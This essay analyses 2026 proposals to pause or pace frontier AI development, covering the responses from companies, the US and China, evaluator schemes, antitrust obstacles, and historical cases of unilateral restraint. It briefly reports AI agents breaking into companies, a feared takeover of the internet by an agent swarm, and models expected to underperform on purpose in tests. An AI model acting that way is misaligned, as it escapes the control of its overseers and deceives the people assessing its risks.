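*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, found that nobody slowed down after Anthropic's call. Google and Meta both released products that week, though these must have been ready beforehand. Anthropic's own release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after the report, was more awkward. It broke no promise, because Anthropic had only offered to stop if others did, but such an offer commits a developer to very little when nobody expects the others to stop.

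The second call was "Pacing the Frontier", a petition by more than 1,200 AI employees that appeared on 28 July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause, only the ability to have one later.

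By September, some insiders wanted more than that. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

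Amodei published his first essay on pacing that Saturday, 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. And the break-in at Hugging Face made him fear that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers would have had only weak models to study, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

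1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. This was the only part of the three calls that committed the party making the call to anything, and it concerned inspection rather than speed.

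### What other companies matched

Altman and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay within two days, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported it too. Alberto reports that Altman also committed OpenAI to letting independent evaluators in. This is the clearest case of matching in 2026, because a direct competitor promised the same measure almost as soon as the first company announced it.

Evaluators don't slow a company down, however. Anthropic did lose time when it delayed pretraining in November, and OpenAI responded with an essay in favour of limits but no delay. These two cases suggest that competitors are quick to match restraint that doesn't delay their work, and slow to match restraint that does, if they match it at all. But two cases are very few, and OpenAI has had only days to respond to the second.

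Amodei tries to encourage other companies to match Anthropic's responsible practices through his "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may name the practice whether or not they care about it, which would give other companies a false impression. The mechanism should work best for practices that outsiders can see and competitors can copy without falling behind, so it suits embedded evaluators much better than a delayed training run.

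OpenAI's position had changed considerably since the spring. Altman had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", and in June OpenAI argued that elected governments, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI. Between June and September, OpenAI's agents broke into another company and many of its staff signed the July letter. Either event could have influenced Altman more than anything a competitor wrote.

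Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits, including one in Massachusetts. A company can welcome voluntary evaluators and oppose compulsory ones without contradicting itself, perhaps because it thinks the law is badly written. But OpenAI can dismiss voluntary evaluators, so a competitor deciding whether to slow down has much more reason to rely on mandatory auditors.

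### Washington's refusal

President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down the day after Amodei's essay. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears and said the United States should keep its lead over China, according to *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Altman replied, in effect, that a slowdown could win the president the Nobel Peace Prize.

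Other officials gave the same reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its advantage and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

Bessent treats it as certain that China would carry on. Nobody has tested this, because the United States has never offered China a pause. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" for his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down.

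Although the administration rules out a general slowdown, it had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June and had held up one of OpenAI's. It evidently accepts that an AI model can be too dangerous to release. But the second step of Amodei's plan needs the government's help with a general slowdown, which it still refuses.

### The "Cold War playbook" and other Chinese answers

An editorial of 13 September in the Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. The newspaper belongs to the People's Daily, the official organ of the Communist Party, so the editorial carries some weight, but it is not a government statement. Many reports nevertheless attribute the phrase to China, and Alberto wrongly attributes it to Xi Jinping himself.

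The government's own answer was milder. Asked about the essay the next day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI and that all parties should work together. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, adds that the commerce ministry called the essay proof that America sought technological hegemony. This may be a mistake, because the Associated Press connects the ministry's criticism to accusations about distillation that America made a few days before the essay.

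The editorial argues that Amodei wants to stifle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown later, once the gap is wider. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) lists the three measures the editorial objects to: a ban on selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, a crackdown on distillation, and tighter security against the theft of AI models. Amodei does ask for all three. The objection to tighter security is weak, since any company may protect itself against theft, but the objection to the order of events is stronger. In November he still wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China while maintaining export controls.

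Chinese commentators made the same point. Xiang Ligang, who writes about technology policy, said that Amodei admits pacing will need China's cooperation but still wants to widen the American lead (The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*). The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua thought the whole debate was insincere. He said that "no company will actually slow down" because each wants the others to slow while it keeps running (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Anthropic's delay in November is only weak evidence against that prediction, because it lasted six weeks.

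Chinese state media and officials still acknowledge that AI poses risks. The state newspaper China Daily compared the American plan to a club that writes its rules before drawing up the guest list, but it also said the two countries should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone, and welcomed a planned dialogue on safety (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks, but The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that a top security official accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantage to hold others back.

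These answers can't show how China would respond if American companies slowed down and asked for nothing, because Amodei tied his slowdown to measures against China, and Beijing was responding to both. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised this difficulty when she asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

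The Fudan analysis is a useful comparison because it appeared in June, when Anthropic's call for a pause was not tied to new measures against China. Its tone is much calmer: it expresses doubt about Anthropic's motives and about whether anyone could verify a pause, but it does not mention a Cold War. The tone may differ only because academics wrote the analysis, rather than an editorial writer.

It also gives a reason for Chinese distrust unrelated to chips. The two limits on military use that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon mainly protect Americans. The Financial Times had also reported that Anthropic sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. An official in Beijing who knew this would not see Anthropic as a neutral party when it called for a pause.

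### The charge that the leaders want protection

Critics in the United States and China suspect that the companies calling for a slowdown want to preserve their lead. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said in June that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that would suppress cheaper open models. The analyst Holger Mueller asked whether Anthropic wanted to protect its position or slow its competitors. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. The timing added to the suspicion, because Anthropic had filed confidentially for its stock-market listing three days before its June report.

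The suspicion has a basis, because a joint pause lets the leader keep its lead and its customers, while a lone pause gives some of that lead away. Proposing a joint pause is therefore weak evidence of a leader's sincerity, and a unilateral step that sets the leader back is better evidence. Anthropic's June offer was a proposal for a joint pause, and its November delay was a unilateral step of this kind.

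In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposal would burden other developers, because it asks the government to require testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing. Karpf would prefer regulators who hold companies liable for harm.

The two men are closer on that last point than Karpf's article suggests. In his November essay, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability. A company that only wanted protection would usually ask for a single national rule and a shield against lawsuits. But Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, both of which would help Anthropic commercially.

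The motive may matter less than who would lose out. Even a follower that sincerely fears AI has a reason to reject a freeze that leaves it permanently behind, and none of the three calls offered followers anything in return.

### Letting outsiders check

In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators are meant to shorten the monitoring lag. They check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

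Karpf thinks the comparison with bank supervisors fails, because their presence is required by law and backed by heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are assessing, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people invested in that company. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

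These are good reasons not to treat evaluators as regulators, but a competitor deciding whether to match a pause needs much less from them. It needs a truthful answer to a simple question, such as whether a training run has started. A poorly paid evaluator can give that answer if the company allows them to share it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is an early test of how much a company will disclose. METR saw internal data and published its conclusion about how much faster Anthropic was moving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since details of how AI accelerates research are close to instructions for doing it, but it leaves rivals having to take METR's word for the result. METR was willing to contradict Anthropic, however, and said that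 the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Pacing AI development also requires measuring how fast models are improving. Governments have often used the computing power used to train a model as a rough measure of its capability. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, questioned that measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains, and that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A limit set at that level would have missed those models, including some that advanced the frontier.

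Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests limiting what a company spends on research as a whole instead of on one model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had proposed rules of this kind in response to the July letter. It sets out four options:

- A temporary pause. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which leaves none for training.
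- Fixed shares. At least 70 per cent might go to customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable.
- A waiting period. Companies could use AI for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- A ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company would have to stay under a limit.

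Nobody can reliably tell safety research from capability research, so the second option would require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would use up its own resources while its competitors shared the benefit. The AI Futures Project still expects some leakage, equal to another 5 per cent spent on capabilities. It also expects companies to try to make their models underperform in tests, so it would have auditors train the models further to bring out hidden abilities.

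The project considers the fourth option the best if governments can carry it out well. In its example, each of three companies is limited to about a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe a month. Over 18 months that adds up to a 42 per cent risk, compared with the 75 per cent that the project assumes for an unrestrained race. However, a monthly limit doesn't restrict the number of months, and three years at the limit would bring the total to 66 per cent. The risk assessments would also depend on judgement, so a hostile government could use them to punish one company, which it couldn't easily do with fixed shares.

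### Antitrust law and a legal speed limit

Even companies that trusted each other and could check on each other might not be allowed to pause development together. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such an agreement against its harms, but they condemn some kinds whatever the justification, such as agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

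Felstead shows how the legal risk depends on how a pause is designed. He considers a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. They all resume once the danger is under control.

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
| --- | --- |
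| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a contract with a shared auditor, which triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| The companies sign an agreement with one another | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |

The features that make a pause believable, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists.

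A safety defence might not succeed in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the possible harm is much larger. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, damages of triple the actual loss, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if a friendly federal administration chooses not to. They might well advise against a pause even if the courts would eventually uphold it.

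The law therefore favours unilateral action, which is lawful but which Anthropic and Felstead both expect to achieve little. Felstead would like the antitrust agencies to publish guidance on safety cooperation. A federal statute requiring developers to stop at a certain level of capability would be cleaner, because obeying it would not be a conspiracy, but he considers this the least likely outcome in the near term.

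Amodei's November essay outlines a law of this sort, with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limit is the 60-to-90-day wait of which Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. The difference is larger than it sounds. If a company finished a frontier model every 48 days, which was the interval between Anthropic's autumn releases, these would be the best models it could use to develop the next one:

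| Waiting period | Best model available for capability research |
| --- | --- |
| 14 days | The newest, 71 per cent of the time |
| 60 days | The second newest, 75 per cent of the time |
| 90 days | The third newest, 88 per cent of the time |
| 9 months | The sixth or seventh newest |

A wait required by law would slow every American company, but it would not bind China. If Chinese models trail by six to 12 months, American researchers working with models two or three months old would still have tools three to ten months ahead of their Chinese competitors'. Under the nine-month rule, they could be anything from three months behind to three months ahead. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. That would reduce the loss, but the shorter wait is still easier to defend to a government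 that worries about China.

### What the two governments have put in writing

The main American document is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. It asks each company to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft and Amazon were represented at the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

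The accord brings outside checks closer to being normal. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, it names no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could both comply and still be impossible to compare. It also sets no limit on speed. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law. Until then, the accord is voluntary, so the protection Felstead expects from a statute would not obviously cover any agreement they made about pace.

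The United States and China have agreed to less in writing. After Xi's state visit in September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow AI development.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but did not say what these were. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

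Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement covers who decides to use a weapon, not how fast either country develops AI. Neither government has promised, in writing or in any reported conversation, to slow down if the other does.

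## Earlier cases of unilateral restraint and preventive attack

Governments and scientists have halted other dangerous work without a binding promise from their rivals, and historians know how those cases ended. For each case, we ask whether rivals could see if the actor complied, whether the actor gave up something it valued, whether the rival matched its restraint, and what followed.

### Two halts to nuclear testing

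On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, and called on the United States and Britain to stop too. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. The timing infuriated President Eisenhower, though he had told advisers in 1954 that accepting a halt could put the Russians "on the spot", according to the National Security Archive.

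McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, traces the episode through declassified American records. The United States went ahead with its planned tests and added more, because Eisenhower was considering a halt afterwards. In August he announced that the halt would begin on 31 October. The Soviet Union then carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in the first days of November. The prospect of a halt had made both sides hurry to test, but after those last Soviet tests neither held another test series for almost three years.

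At first, American experts thought they could detect underground explosions as small as about 5 kilotons. By January 1959, data from the last American tests before the halt had raised that threshold to about 20 kilotons, more than the Hiroshima bomb. The United States now wanted many inspections on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three a year.

Fear of secret tests did more to undermine the halt in nuclear testing than any secret test is known to have done. In April 1961, American intelligence concluded that the Soviets had probably not cheated, because getting caught would have done them too much political damage. A month later, a White House aide, Robert Komer, wrote that the military case for testing again rested mainly on the growing risk that the Soviets would cheat. Eisenhower had himself approved secret experiments with nuclear yields below that of a pound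 of TNT.

By the summer of 1961, after a hostile summit in Vienna, each side mostly wanted the other to be blamed for ending the halt in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume testing and did so two days later, so it had evidently prepared while the halt was still in force. The United States followed on 15 September with hastily assembled tests of little scientific value. In 1963 the two countries and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed underground tests, which are harder to detect.

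The collapse made the next attempt harder. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing on 6 August 1985 and extended the halt several times, until February 1987. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) counts more than 20 American tests in those 19 months. It quotes Jack Matlock, later ambassador to Moscow, who recalled that officials with 1961 in mind were determined "never to be taken in again".

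Time reported that on 5 December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined a halt to nuclear testing, which American officials complained they could not verify. Later that month President Reagan decided that the country would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, so verification was not the main obstacle.

More importantly, the two countries were at different stages of modernising their arsenals. The United States was partway through a modernisation programme begun in 1981, and Reagan wanted to protect his planned missile defences. The Soviet Union started only one new strategic missile programme that decade. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests", so a joint halt to testing would stop the Americans from catching up.

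Gorbachev's persistence with the moratorium caused him difficulty at home. In August 1986 the American government's foreign-media analysts at FBIS (1986) noticed that he was making unusual efforts to justify the halt to the Soviet public. By 8 December, Soviet officials were proposing to resume testing after the first American test of 1987, according to the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986). In a public statement ten days later, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1986), Moscow said its restraint could not last "indefinitely" and counted 24 American tests, four of them unannounced.

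The halt still helped revive talks on testing, which led to a joint verification experiment in 1988 and the ratification of two older treaties in 1990. Bidgood and Revill cite several scholars who think it also weakened Western distrust of Moscow. Nothing in their account suggests that the United States tested faster because the Soviets had stopped.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, take such weapons off its ships, and stand down its bombers, whatever Moscow did. He also listed steps he hoped the Soviet Union would take. Gorbachev answered eight days later with a similar list and some additions.

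Some of this was visible at once. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes crews taxiing their bombers away from the alert areas at all 11 American bases the day after the speech. But the promises were not legally binding, and neither side could inspect the other's stores. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says it is therefore hard to be sure how far each country complied, but estimates that the two withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons from service. The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 in four years, mostly because of these cuts, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016).

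Both governments had reasons to want the cuts anyway. A failed coup in August had raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Sokov and Potter explain in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that one of Moscow's main worries was control of short-range weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Money was also a factor, since Bush faced a large deficit and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. The American navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships.

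The tactical nuclear weapons were numerous, but their military value had fallen. The United States also implicitly reserved the right to put weapons back on ships in a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*.

Gorbachev's reply included another one-year halt to nuclear testing. When he made the same offer in 1985, the United States did not stop testing. This time the offer prompted a bill in Congress, and in October 1992 Bush signed into law an American moratorium that the United States has kept to since. By then the Cold War was over, both countries had largely completed their modernisation programmes, and the two presidents had worked together against Iraq.

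### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work. But Nixon's advisers thought the weapons acted too slowly and unpredictably to be of much use on the battlefield or as a deterrent. The United States kept its nuclear and chemical weapons.

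The United States tried to prove that it had ended its biological weapons programme. Journalists watched the destruction of the stockpile, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories, though he complained that the visit was superficial.

The Soviet Union publicly matched the renunciation. It dropped its opposition to a separate ban on biological weapons and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. However, Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the approval of a massive secret expansion of the Soviet programme to the end of 1971. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of which were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. Its staff reached 25,000 to 32,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*.

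The treaty included no way to check compliance, because American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site inspection from the British draft. Western governments got firm evidence only when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in 1989, after a delay of about 18 years, which would be called a monitoring lag in discussions of AI.

Nixon's 1969 decision to end the American biological weapons programme probably didn't cause the Soviet Union to expand its own. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, mentions a secret decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match an American programme. He attributes the expansion mainly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who wanted money for genetic engineering and knew that the leadership would pay for weapons sooner than for medicines. Distrust of the United States also helped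 Ovchinnikov, as the KGB told weapons scientists that the Americans were still at work, and some Soviet officials probably believed it.

American agencies had encouraged that belief. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a covert offensive programme, contradicting the signal that another part of the government was working hard to send. The White House didn't learn of this until early 1971. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book says the deception may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that it had not affected the decision.

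The United States lost little security. Leitenberg found that Soviet biological weapons could not have reached the American mainland outside Alaska. Europe and China were within range, so other countries bore most of the risk of American restraint.

### The pause in genetic engineering

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new toxin genes, resistance to antibiotics or DNA from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique the year before, so the leaders in the field were putting off some of their own experiments.

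About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in June 1976. Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere had observed the pause. Outsiders could not monitor every laboratory, but biologists were rewarded mainly for publishing, and one who broke the pause could not have published the results without admitting it.

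That check doesn't work on people who never intend to publish. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building a secret programme to apply the same techniques to weapons. It is not known whether the weapons laboratories carried out any of the postponed experiments during those months. The organisers had left biological warfare off the agenda.

### Israel's attack on Osirak

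On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was close to starting up. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack.

Israel's 1981 strike destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that it led Iraq to start a covert nuclear weapons programme where none had existed before. Saddam Hussein's scientists turned to enriching uranium, which they could do without a large foreign-built reactor. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a much larger effort than Western intelligence had suspected.

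Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and the investment from $400 million to $10 billion. Before the 2003 invasion, he made claims about Iraqi weapons that turned out to be false, so his exact figures may be unreliable.

Defenders of the strike can reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. But she also finds that by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons, and only a war over Kuwait, which Israel could not have foreseen, stopped it. Outsiders could not find this later programme, whereas French engineers and international inspectors could visit the single building that had been the most worrying part of Iraq's nuclear work before the strike.

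### Which conditions recur

| Case | Could rivals see compliance? | Did the actor give up something it valued? | Did the rival match? | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test halt, 1958–61 | Large tests yes, small ones no | Yes, on both sides | Yes, after seven months | Collapse, then a partial ban |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Mostly | Less than the United States would have | No | Soviet tests resumed, talks revived |
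| Biological weapons, 1969 | Partly | Little | In public only | A treaty and a secret Soviet expansion |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Partly | Many weapons of declining value | Yes, after eight days | Deep cuts, never in a treaty |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Through publications | Some months of research | Yes, among open laboratories | Safety rules |
| Osirak, 1981 | The reactor yes, the later programme no | Iraq lost its reactor by force | No restraint to match | A secret weapons programme |

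Being able to observe the other side's restraint mattered less in these cases than arguments about AI suggest. The 1991 withdrawals held although neither side could inspect the other, while the United States refused to match a Soviet halt to nuclear testing that it could largely observe. Hidden cheating became a serious problem when one side could gain a lot from it, or when the other side believed it could.

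In the two cases where restraint held best, the withdrawals of 1991 and the pause in genetic engineering, the parties feared a danger other than each other. They were worried about stray warheads in the first case and escaped bacteria in the second, and would have had some reason to stop even if nobody else did. Each side also gave up roughly as much as the other by stopping. In 1985, by contrast, Washington would have given up much more than Moscow in a joint halt. Bidgood and Revill conclude that rivals are more likely to match restraint when they are at similar stages of weapons development.

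They also advise governments to choose measures that require a significant sacrifice and are hard to reverse, because gestures that give up little look like propaganda. It is difficult to choose such measures and also make them easy for the other side to match. Bush and Gorbachev managed to do both because each had thousands of weapons that had once been important and no longer were.

McDonnell explains the first test halt by arguing that cooperation lasts when neither side expects to gain on the other, leaders look years ahead, and cheating is hard to hide. All three conditions weakened between 1958 and 1961. When the 1991 withdrawals took place, the first two conditions held but the third did not, which suggests trust can sometimes make up for poor verification.

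Restraint rarely provoked a rival to speed up. The clearest acceleration came before the 1958 testing halt, when both sides rushed to test. The Soviet biological expansion had other causes. The strike on Osirak, the only one of the six cases that used force, is the strongest example of a destabilising act. But six cases are very few, and four of them involve the same two governments. Bidgood and Revill warn against generalising from the three they studied.

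### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Suspicion about timing carries over well from nuclear testing to AI. Both Soviet test halts followed a burst of Soviet tests, and American presidents complained about the timing each time. Anthropic's critics made much the same complaint about its November delay.

A training run is much harder to detect than an underground nuclear test, which sends out seismic waves that instruments in other countries can pick up. Training produces heat and uses electricity, but so does a data centre that only serves customers. In this respect AI is closer to biology, where equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Frontier AI does need bigger buildings than a germ laboratory, so a rival would probably know where the work was going on, but it would need someone inside to learn whether it had stopped.

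Profit is a larger difference. Armies don't earn revenue from nuclear warheads, and in 1991 both governments saved money by getting rid of them. An AI company that pauses loses revenue but still has to pay for computing power. Only the pause in genetic engineering came near a commercial market, and it happened shortly before that market developed. Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A few years later, with investors waiting for products, the same scientists might have found it much harder to stop.

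AI methods also spread quickly, through products, papers and staff who change jobs, so a leader that stops can't take back what its followers have already learned. The United States had this problem when it gave up biological weapons. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its biological munitions.

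The slow pace of the older cases may be the biggest obstacle to applying them to AI. The Biological Weapons Convention came more than 28 months after Nixon's announcement, and the two test treaties were ratified five years after Gorbachev first halted nuclear testing. States could wait because their arsenals changed slowly and they kept enough weapons to deter an attack in the meantime. An AI company with a three-month lead would use it up long before the end of a 28-month wait for its rivals to respond.
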